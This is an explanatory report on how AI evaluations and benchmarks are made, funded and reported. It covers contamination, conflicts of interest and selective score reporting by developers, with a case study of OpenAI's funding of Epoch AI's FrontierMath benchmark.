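# Who builds AI evaluations: makers, incentives and conflicts of interest

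## What an AI evaluation is and who has a part in it

An AI evaluation is an organised assessment of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how risky it is. For example, a team of biologists may spend a week trying to get dangerous laboratory advice out of a chatbot, or a program may put ten thousand multiple-choice questions to it overnight and count the right answers. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, so that people can compare systems. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their scores. Developers, the companies that train and release AI models, run many evaluations, and universities, non-profit organisations, commercial testing firms and governments run others.

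*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI benchmark as having two main parts, a test dataset and a metric. The dataset pairs each question with the answer its makers want, which researchers call the ground truth. The metric is the rule that turns a system's answers into a number. Many benchmarks run automatically, without a person judging each answer. A large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, often marks the answers, according to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2026).

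Evaluation scores affect the decisions of people who never see the questions. According to Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, buyers and policymakers tend to rely on developers' published results instead of testing systems themselves, partly because reading a number takes no computing power. Companies use high scores to attract customers and investors. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on one benchmark, the ARC-AGI puzzle test. Researchers use scores to decide which changes to a model count as improvements, and so what to work on next.

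Scores also affect whether a company releases a model. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, describes the usual procedure. Staff first test whether a new model has crossed a danger threshold, such as giving substantial help with biological weapons. If it has, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks also help determine which general-purpose models count as posing "systemic risk", which brings extra legal obligations.

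### The life of one test question

An evaluation score results from a series of decisions. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and distinguished the phenomenon a test is about, the task that stands in for it, the metric, and the claim people make from the result. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. A hypothetical legal benchmark shows how many people can be involved in these decisions.

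Someone has to propose what an evaluation will measure. Suppose a developer hopes to sell its model to law firms and funds a university group to build a test of "legal reasoning". The professor in charge could take that to mean recalling statutes, spotting the legal issue in a client's story, or drafting an argument, and each reading leads to a different test. In the review, about 48% of the benchmarks that defined what they measured used a definition that other researchers could contest.

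The group then needs questions. It pays a data supplier, a company that mainly sells developers expert-written training material, human ratings or practice tasks. The supplier hires a lawyer in Los Angeles by the hour, and she writes: "A tenant moves out and leaves the flat undamaged. How many days does the landlord have to return the deposit?" Bean and colleagues found newly handwritten items like hers in 43% of benchmarks, items from older benchmarks in another 43%, items from human exams and other existing sources in 38%, and items from language models in 31%. Many benchmarks mix these sources.

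The lawyer enters 21 days, the limit in California, as the right answer. In New York the limit is 14 days, and German statute sets no fixed number. A second Californian lawyer checks the item and agrees. The ground truth is now 21 days, so a model that gives the New York limit loses the point.

A graduate student writes the scoring program. If it looks for an exact match, as 81% of the benchmarks in the review do for at least some of their items, it marks "three weeks" wrong. It also rejects "that depends on where the tenant lives", which is what a careful lawyer would say. If the student uses a second language model to mark the answers, both might pass, but the score then depends on how well that model marks.

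An engineer at the developer runs the finished test on the company's new model. He chooses the wording of the instructions, how many attempts the model gets, and a "temperature" setting that controls how much its answers vary. These choices can change the result. The Frontier Model Forum reports that outsiders who repeat a developer's test may find that results are surprisingly sensitive to small changes in wording. Suppose the model scores 71% on a single attempt, and 83% when it answers five times and submits its most frequent answer. The marketing department publishes the 83%, which is accurate if a footnote gives the conditions. Some developers have gone further. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) recounts an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, said that the company's Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different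 models for different benchmarks.

Finally, a newspaper reports that an AI system has scored 83% in legal reasoning. The article doesn't mention California, the five attempts or the marking rule. Nobody in the chain has lied, and each of them could defend the decision they made, but a reader of the headline can't find out what those decisions were. Official guidance covers only some of these decisions. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft released for comment by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, has three stages: set objectives and select benchmarks, run the evaluation, then analyse and report the results. By the time an evaluator following it chooses a benchmark, somebody else has usually settled the questions and answers.

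### The participants and their motives

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, sort the participants into six types: model providers, evaluation providers, consumers, regulators, funders and media. They drew up the list for a computer simulation, and it is a good starting point. However, it groups university laboratories with investor-backed firms, although their incentives differ, and it has no separate type for data suppliers or for the people who write and label the questions. Governments also run tests and pay for them, in addition to regulating. The table below splits the types accordingly.

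| Participant | Usual part in an evaluation | What it can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Pay for, write and run tests; grant access to models; publish scores | Sales, investment, guidance for training, evidence to show regulators |
| Universities | Design benchmarks and publish them | Citations, grants, influence over what other researchers work on |
| Non-profit organisations | Build tests and assess risks | Donations, access to unreleased models, a voice in policy |
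| Companies that sell evaluations | Run leaderboards and private tests | Fees, customers, investment |
| Data suppliers | Recruit experts; sell questions and ratings | Contracts with developers, publicity for their experts |
| Question writers and annotators | Write items and label the right answers | Pay, sometimes credit as authors |
| Governments | Set rules, run tests, fund research | Knowledge of risks, better purchasing, support for national policy |
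| Funders | Pay for tests, for developers, or for both | Financial return, or progress on a cause |
| Buyers | Choose systems with the help of scores | A cheap way to compare products |
| The press | Repeat and interpret scores | A story with a simple number in it |

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that build models, asking about tests of social impact such as bias and environmental cost. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another said that companies had stopped reporting environmental costs because they did not want to look bad. The interviews suggest that a company's interests affect which tests it runs and how it presents the results. Ten interviews cannot establish how common these attitudes are, however, and the attitudes may not extend to tests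 of coding ability, which developers have stronger commercial reasons to measure than carbon emissions.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that private test makers will spend too little on good tests. A question separates the best models only if its difficulty is close to what those models can manage; once they all get it right, it no longer distinguishes between them. As models improve, makers need ever harder questions, which few experts can write, so the cost rises. In the paper's economic model, society would choose the investment *I* that maximises *V*(*B*) − *C*(*I*), where *V*(*B*) is the value to everyone of a test with validity *B*, and *C*(*I*) is the cost. A private maker collects only a fraction α of that value, so it maximises α*V*(*B*) − *C*(*I*) and invests less.

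The result follows if the maker's only reward is a share of the test's value to the public. A data supplier that uses a difficult benchmark to advertise its experts has another reason to invest, and might spend heavily on a test that makes expert questions look indispensable. Esposito and Zhang's figures on the scarcity of experts come from micro1, which is itself a data supplier. The people who do the writing and labelling are often in a much weaker position. Branford and Kraft describe low and unstable pay, gig work and isolation.

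### Inside tests, outside tests and secret questions

An evaluation is first-party if the developer tests its own system and third-party if an outside body does, regardless of who wrote the questions. The engineer in the example ran a first-party evaluation when he used the university's legal benchmark to test his employer's model. Developers often publish such results in a system card, a document that accompanies a model and reports its tests and risks. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) names OpenAI and Meta among the companies that publish system cards, while Google emphasises "model cards" and Microsoft issues "transparency notes" with similar contents.

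Outside assessors are not always independent of the developer. The Frontier Model Forum gives three uses for third-party assessors: checking the developer's own tests, trying different methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks. An assessor that supplies staff is close to being a contractor. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers also decide who gets access to their models and in what form. Many rigorous audits need more access than the ability to type questions and read replies.

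A score means little if the model has already seen the questions, no matter who runs the test. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It inflates the score because the model can reproduce an answer without working it out. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also counts paraphrases and translations as contamination. Test items can get in by accident, when a developer collects web pages that contain them, or on purpose, when someone adds them to raise the score. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that people copy new benchmarks across code repositories and discussion forums so quickly that even restricted ones may end up in training data.

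The effect can be large enough to overturn a ranking. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four publicly available models questions from 20 benchmarks and let each model keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, then reproduced other questions from the same tests word for word, with the stored answers. These included 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked items, the model's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it went from first of the four to last. The penalty is severe, since the model might have solved some of those problems anyway. But it is hard to see how it could have reproduced them, down to a typing error in one, without having trained on them. The paper distinguishes this from "benchmaxxing", in which a developer trains a model on questions that resemble the test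 but not on the test itself.

The common defence against contamination is a holdout set, a group of test items that the evaluator keeps secret from developers to check a score. NIST, a US government agency, offers a version of this in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a programme with testing from summer 2026. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs them on data that it keeps in a closed environment. Organisations that contribute data learn how leading models perform on their own problems, and developers learn how they compare with rivals. But outsiders cannot inspect hidden questions for mistakes or slant, so they have to trust whoever holds them, and they need to know who else has a copy.

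### Conflicts of interest and political choices

A conflict of interest is a tie, through money, ownership, employment, access or policy, that gives an evaluator a reason to prefer one result, whether or not the evaluator acts on it. Medicine has dealt with this problem for longer than AI has. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter for American doctors and medical researchers, distinguishes a primary interest, such as sound research, from secondary interests, such as income or promotion. A conflict exists when circumstances put the primary interest at risk, so saying that someone has one is a judgment about their situation rather than about them.

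People with a conflict of interest often ask to be judged by their motives or the quality of their work. The National Academies answer that outsiders can seldom establish motives, and that many people who depend on a professional's decision cannot judge it, or can do so only after the damage is done. Both answers also apply to AI testing, where few readers of a score could redo the test.

*IBIB* (2026) ranks eleven business AI products, several of them from competitors of Iterate.ai, which sells such systems and employs everyone who wrote the paper. The paper discloses this and also states that it ranks no Iterate product, that Iterate paid the $245.99 computing bill, and that the other vendors had no chance to reply before publication. This is a clear conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that any position in the ranking is wrong. Evidence of bias would have to come from elsewhere,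 such as an outsider repeating the test and getting a different order, which is difficult when the test data are private.

Conflict-of-interest rules tend to focus on money because it is easier to count than other interests, though it is not necessarily more corrupting. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain, and calls for research into when and how they sway evaluators.

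In testing, a political choice is a decision about whose interests, values or knowledge should count, on which reasonable people could differ. Someone can make such a choice without any conflict of interest. The Los Angeles lawyer gained nothing by making 21 days the right answer; she wrote down the law she knew. But on a benchmark full of such items, a model that knows Californian law will score higher than one that knows German or Kenyan law, and developers who want a high score will train their models accordingly. Somebody has to choose which laws to include, since no test can cover the law of every country. Calling the benchmark "Californian tenancy law" rather than "legal reasoning" would avoid misleading readers about that choice.

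Real benchmarks have the same problem. Branford and Kraft cite an analysis of 20 question-answering datasets in which several had a disproportionate number of questions about men and about Western places. Elite Western institutions had made most of the popular ones. Eriksson and colleagues endorse the view that no benchmark is neutral. That is hard to dispute when it comes to choosing what to test and how to label it, but it applies less to a single arithmetic problem, whose answer is the same in every country. Tests of how a model ought to behave are the most vulnerable to this problem. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) warns that they can entrench the values of their designers, who are often machine-learning researchers or large technology companies. It adds that those values need not be wrong, but may conflict with the values of other professions or nations.

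## Who makes and pays for the evaluations that AI companies report

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes an announcement with a table of benchmark scores, and often a longer system card about tests and risks. Researchers who counted the evaluations in both kinds of document found that developers themselves run most of the evaluations in system cards, and that more of the people who write the benchmarks in announcements work in industry than in universities.

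### Evaluators and funders in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, links every evaluation in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. The cards describe frontier models, the most capable of their time. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% are internal to the developer. At most about 166 come from outside bodies, or roughly two per card.

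The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards because few organisations do this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) identifies only a small number of specialised private evaluators, such as Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and METR, and a few government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. METR depends on companies for access. An evaluator that tests several companies' models can compare them, but a flaw in its method affects every company's results.

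Some evaluators receive money from developers they help evaluate. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* also finds that funding for outside evaluations comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources and is more concentrated than chance would produce. Some overlap would arise even if funders were assigned at random. If twenty evaluators each had two funders picked at random from a list of forty, the average funder would support one evaluator, but about a quarter would support two or more. To test whether chance explains the concentration, statisticians commonly reassign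 the funders at random thousands of times and count how often the result is as concentrated as the real network. Even a clear result would not show that funders coordinate, since a foundation with a large budget can support more evaluators than one with a small budget.

Because funding is concentrated, a few funders influence which risks evaluators study. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for new benchmarks as part of its work on AI risks that could threaten billions of lives. The British and American AI safety institutes soon used several of the tests it paid for, LAB-Bench (biology), Cybench (hacking) and a set of METR's tasks, to examine Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Perhaps nobody else would have paid for those tests. But a funder more worried about discrimination or working conditions would have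 paid for different ones, and the two governments would have had different tests available.

Other places have little lasting capacity to test AI. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* looked for African evaluators with their own computing power, a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, and found none that documents all three. Kenya's AI safety institute comes closest, with a team and a mandate. Funders tend to pay for single projects, which can produce good evaluations but do not keep a team together to retest a model after each update.

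Research on who funds evaluations depends on what evaluators and funders disclose, and even full disclosure can be hard to classify. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that in 2025 the non-profit evaluator received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. The donations came without conditions, and the companies themselves gave nothing. Developer money therefore made up 38% of Transluce's revenue that year if employees' donations are counted, and none of it if only company payments are. A list of grants would also miss investments. Epoch AI's *Our funding* says that the research group, which also runs evaluations, keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio.

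Staff also move between evaluators, developers and funders. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve evaluation organisations, for such moves. He cites the chief executive of the evaluator Guidelight, who used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that the Forum's standard for independence, which Transluce follows, lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The objection about donors is stronger, because a shareholder gains when the company does well, while a former employee may not, and may even have left because of a disagreement.

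### The benchmarks in release announcements

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, studied announcements instead of system cards. They chose 11 prominent developers, including OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and read the main announcement for each of 139 models that these developers released in 2025. They recorded by hand all 231 benchmarks that the announcements mentioned and looked up who had written each one. They call the resulting dataset Benchmarking-Cultures-25.

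The table below gives the percentage of benchmark authors who work in each sector. "Western" and "Chinese" refer to the developers that announced the scores, not to the authors.

| Developers | Benchmarks counted | Authors in industry | Authors in academia | Authors at non-profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 43.9 | 39.0 | 10.1 |
| All | Published in 2025 | 49.3 | 33.0 | 6.8 |
| Western | All | 52.3 | 38.2 | 9.1 |
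| Western | Published in 2025 | 64.5 | 27.9 | 7.4 |
| Chinese | All | 42.6 | 42.8 | 14.7 |
| Chinese | Published in 2025 | 46.2 | 45.4 | 8.3 |

Baack and colleagues conclude that industry is taking over from universities. The figures fit that view, but they come from a single year of announcements. Older benchmarks appear in the data only if companies still used them in 2025, and academic tests may stay in use longer than industry ones. The figures also count authors rather than benchmarks, so a benchmark with a hundred contributors counts for more than one with three.

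For 36 of the 231 benchmarks, a developer announced its own model's score on a test it had made, alone or with others. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own benchmarks. Just over half of the 36 came out in 2025. A developer may have a good reason to write a test, such as knowing what its customers use the model for. But it can also see how its own models perform on draft questions before it chooses the final set, which its rivals can't do with theirs.

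Developers also choose which tests to mention. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in only one release each. The most popular was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition for school students. It appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed, and the tenth most popular appeared in 24.5%. A customer comparing two companies' models may therefore find few tests that both announcements mention. Scores on different tests can't be compared directly, because 80% on an easy test can be a worse result than 40% on a hard one.

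Two companies can also both claim the lead by choosing which results to report. Suppose their models are equally good overall and take the same 20 tests. On each test, one model or the other scores higher, by luck or because the questions suit it. If the differences follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, each model will win about ten tests. If each company then announces only its five largest leads, each will show an average lead of about 3.6 points, and every number will be correct. Companies can also select among models. Some tested private variants on Arena, a ranking whose operator sells services to the companies it ranks, and published only the best.

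Companies may describe a test differently from its makers and from one another. The makers of LiveCodeBench present it as a test of programming, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of release announcements labelled it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning. xAI first put it under "Coding" and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Companies use GPQA Diamond, the second most popular benchmark, as a general measure of a model's capability, but 90% of its questions are about chemistry or physics, and its makers wrote it for research on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

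A company can have innocent reasons to leave out a benchmark, such as that the best models all score above 90% on it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU, a broad exam with questions from many subjects, or on the mathematics test MATH-500. It treats many such gaps as a deliberate response to tests that have become too easy, though it adds that cost or marketing strategy can also explain an omission. Whatever the motive, these omissions put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Indian models had their strongest results on these two tests, and their makers can no longer use them for a direct comparison with the leading models.

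*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates models' general ability from their scores on many tests, also looked for signs that developers train their models for the tests they report or publish only flattering scores. Either practice should make their models look more capable on the reported tests. The researchers therefore estimated ability once from nine benchmarks on which leading developers had reported results, and again from ten on which they had not. They found no statistically significant evidence that models looked more capable on the first set. This is some reassurance that reported scores are not wildly inflated, but with only 19 benchmarks, the analysis could have missed a moderate effect. It also counted a benchmark as reported if any leading developer had published even one score on it, so it is poorly suited to catching a company that picks the tests on which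 its own model does well.

Researchers would need companies' unpublished results to measure directly how selectively they report. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the public evidence on 62 AI systems, warns that companies' private evaluations may be much denser than the public record. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* traces the problem to developers' control of privileged information, which lets them largely decide what is assessed, who assesses it, who pays and what the public sees. An outsider who finds no score for a model therefore can't tell whether the company never ran the test or withheld a result it disliked.

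### Subjects that developers leave to outsiders

None of the 231 benchmarks in the 2025 announcements dealt with bias, potential harms or safety. Baack and colleagues excluded model cards, where companies usually put such results. Reuel and colleagues included them in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*. They collected 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly outside studies and leaderboards, and scored how much detail each gave on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. A report scored 0 for leaving out a subject, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for a full account.

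Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, and outside evaluations scored 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside studies subject by subject and kept only peer-reviewed papers, so nearly every study they kept covered its subject in some detail, while a developer's report got a 0 for each subject it left out. The comparison is good evidence that developers say little about these subjects, but weaker evidence that a typical outsider does more careful work, especially since the scores measure how fully a report describes a test, not the quality of the test.

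Sensitive content got the most consistent attention from both developers and outsiders. One interviewee explained that companies worry about their reputations and already manage offensive output as a risk. Only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of labellers and moderators, and outsiders had hardly studied them either. Outsiders can measure a chatbot's bias by asking it thousands of questions, but they can't find out how many labellers the company hired or how much electricity it used in training unless the company tells them.

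Reporting on some subjects has also declined. Meta published detailed bias results for its early models, OPT and the first two generations of Llama, but only vague statements for its most recent release in the study. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.0 for models released in the second quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. An interviewee at a company said that in the current political climate, bias is "something we downplay." However, the average score for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the last quarter studied, which covered only 11 models.

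Reuel and colleagues left out joint evaluations by developers and bodies such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute, because these mostly deal with other dangers, such as biological weapons. Their finding that developers do little therefore applies to social impact, not to safety testing as a whole. They disclose that some of them had helped build models or evaluations that the study covers, and they applied the same rules to those as to the rest.

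### Whether the evaluator's interests change the score

Knowing who funded an evaluation isn't enough to tell whether the money changed its result. The obvious check is to compare the scores that different parties get for the same model on the same test, but few such comparisons exist. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result.

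When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Differences that large can change a ranking, but they don't necessarily come from bias. One evaluator may have used different instructions, a different temperature setting or a longer limit on the model's answers. Readers usually can't check, because 96.5% of the results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. When a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same model and test, the outside parties had provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. So if a developer's score is higher than an outsider's, readers can't tell whether the company favoured its own product or allowed the model longer answers.

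## FrontierMath, a mathematics test funded by OpenAI

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems of which earlier models had solved 2%. Four months later Epoch AI, the non-profit research group that built the test, ran it on the released version of o3, which solved about 10%. Between the two results, the public learned that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, owned the problems and held most of the answers.

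### How OpenAI's role became public

Epoch wanted a test that would stay hard for several years. According to Epoch AI's methodology page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. A model can reason at length and run small programs before it submits a Python function that returns its answer, often a single whole number. A computer compares that answer with the stored one, so nobody has to read the reasoning. Epoch used only unpublished problems to avoid contamination.

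Such problems are expensive. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says the group approached several possible funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that more than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems and signed agreements to keep them confidential.

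Epoch presented FrontierMath in November 2024, in a paper that did not mention OpenAI. Epoch had asked for permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, but the company agreed only shortly before it announced o3 on 20 December. At the launch, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that every other available model scored below 2%. With o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings", he said, the company got over 25%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer. On the same day, Epoch issued the fifth version of its paper, with a new footnote that thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark" but did not disclose that OpenAI owned the problems and could read them.

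In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians had not known who was paying, and that most had believed only Epoch would use their work. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that the group should have pushed harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. The press reported the story. The title of Meyer (2025), *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, on OpenAI's presentation of o3. Marcus called on the company to explain its arrangement with Epoch and how much it had trained on the material.

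### What the contract gave OpenAI

Epoch then published the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it had the questions and solutions for all of them except a holdout set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to give the questions or answers to anyone else. OpenAI could therefore run FrontierMath on its own models as often as it liked, while Google and Anthropic had to wait for Epoch to test theirs.

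The holdout set was to contain 50 problems, and OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Besiroglu had described the set as "unseen-by-OpenAI", which was true only of the solutions. A company that has the questions can hire mathematicians to solve them or train its model on similar problems. Epoch was still finalising the set in January, so it had no finished holdout set for checking o3's score when OpenAI announced it.

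The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing the company's involvement, but it did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work. This explains why the first paper did not name OpenAI, but not why so many of the people who wrote the problems were unaware of any company sponsor. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, later wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that the group had told only contributors who explicitly asked.

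Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch not to train its models on the problems. Outsiders cannot check exactly what a verbal agreement covers. The exact terms matter because OpenAI could keep a promise not to train on the problems and still use them to decide which of two experimental models to develop further.

### The two scores for o3

Epoch released its own results for o3 on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). It had taken no part in OpenAI's December test, and it offered three possible reasons for the gap between OpenAI's 25% and its own 10%. OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold, which is the software around a model that lets it run programs and use other tools. It might also have allowed more computing power. Finally, the questions differed, because OpenAI used the 180 problems that existed in November 2024 and Epoch used 290 from the completed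 collection.

The change of questions probably can't account for the whole gap. OpenAI's exact score was 25.2%, or about 45 of the 180 problems. If the 290 problems included those 45 and the released o3 solved only those, it would still have scored about 16%. Some of the difference therefore probably comes from the model or its settings, which fits OpenAI's explanation that the released o3 was "tuned for speed", according to Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*.

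OpenAI did not necessarily lie. Chen had mentioned the heavy use of computing power, and the results OpenAI published in December also included a lower-bound score. But a customer who bought access to o3 in April because of the 25% score got a model that solved far fewer of these problems.

Gaps this large may be unusual. Epoch AI compared developers' own scores on the science test GPQA with its own results and found that most agreed closely. But GPQA is a multiple-choice test that models can take without tools, so a better scaffold makes less difference there than on FrontierMath.

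### Hidden funding, early access and training on the test

Critics accused OpenAI and Epoch of hiding OpenAI's funding. They also accused OpenAI of getting privileged access to the problems and perhaps training o3 on them. The evidence for these charges varies widely.

Epoch has admitted that it did not disclose the funding properly. This omission mattered most to the mathematicians, some of whom might have refused to help an AI company or asked for a higher fee. It also misled people who read about the benchmark in November and assumed that no developer had the questions.

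Epoch has also confirmed that OpenAI had privileged access. Sevilla wrote that this access "has diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". It is less clear what OpenAI did with it. A company can gain from having a test without training on the questions, because it can try many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best. If it tests 20 versions that would each solve 20% of such problems in the long run, and luck affects each version independently, the best will score about 24% on a set of 300. In practice the versions would resemble one another, so the gain would be smaller. Such selection could make a close comparison between two companies misleading, but it could not by itself raise a score from 2% to 25%.

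Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly denied that the company had used any FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor o1, but nobody outside the company can verify this. OpenAI announced o3 only about six weeks after Epoch's paper came out, which left little time to use the data, although the company had some of the problems before then.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said in January 2025 that he believed OpenAI's score was accurate but that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on a holdout set. The 10% result isn't evidence of cheating either. A model needs little computing power to repeat a memorised answer, so if o3 did worse because it had less computing power, that counts slightly against memorisation.

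Epoch's best evidence on whether OpenAI trained its models on FrontierMath comes from later models. By 2026 OpenAI had all 290 private questions in the original collection, known as Tiers 1–3, and the solutions to 237 of them. It had also commissioned a harder extension, Tier 4, and had the questions and solutions for 28 of its 48 private problems. Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. If OpenAI trained its models on the solutions it had, the models should do better on those problems than on the rest. The table gives the results from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

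| Model | Problems | Solved, where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, where Epoch holds them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the 20 problems that OpenAI did not have. Epoch saw "no evidence of over-fitting" in the GPT-5.2 Pro result, which would be hard to explain if OpenAI had trained the model on the answers. But the held-back problems may be easier, which could hide a modest advantage on the problems OpenAI had. Epoch could check this by testing models from companies that have never had access to the problems. If Anthropic's models also do much better on the held-back problems, those problems are easier. If they do about equally well on both groups, OpenAI's access did not help its models.

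On Tiers 1–3 the gap goes the other way. Epoch found it was not statistically significant, and with only 53 held-back problems, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about 15 percentage points. The comparison is good evidence against wholesale memorisation, but it could easily miss a small benefit. It also covers models OpenAI released long after o3, so it cannot show how the company got its December 2024 score.

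### Why secret questions require trust

Epoch kept the FrontierMath problems secret to guard against contamination. As with any holdout set, outsiders therefore have to trust whoever holds the questions.

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, propose a compromise in which a benchmark's maker keeps the questions, answers and scoring rules private but publishes what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They base the proposal on the SAT, the American university entrance exam, whose owner keeps the live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

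FrontierMath already came fairly close to this. Epoch published the method, the instructions it gives to models and a few sample problems. It left out information about ownership and access, which a benchmark's makers can omit even when they describe its design in full. FrontierMath was secret from every developer except OpenAI, so secrecy protected competitors' scores better than OpenAI's own score, which was the one that made the news.

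Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. By then, companies and newspapers had been quoting scores from the faulty version for well over a year. Outside mathematicians could check only the dozen public problems, one of which also contained an error.

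The errors do not seem to have favoured OpenAI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that when Epoch retested models on the corrected problems, all their scores rose and the ranking stayed similar. A wrong stored answer normally means that a correct response is marked wrong. It could also help reveal that a model had trained on the answers, since such a model might repeat the mistake. Epoch has the old answers and could check whether models gave them, although a model can also reach a mathematician's wrong answer by making the same mistake independently.

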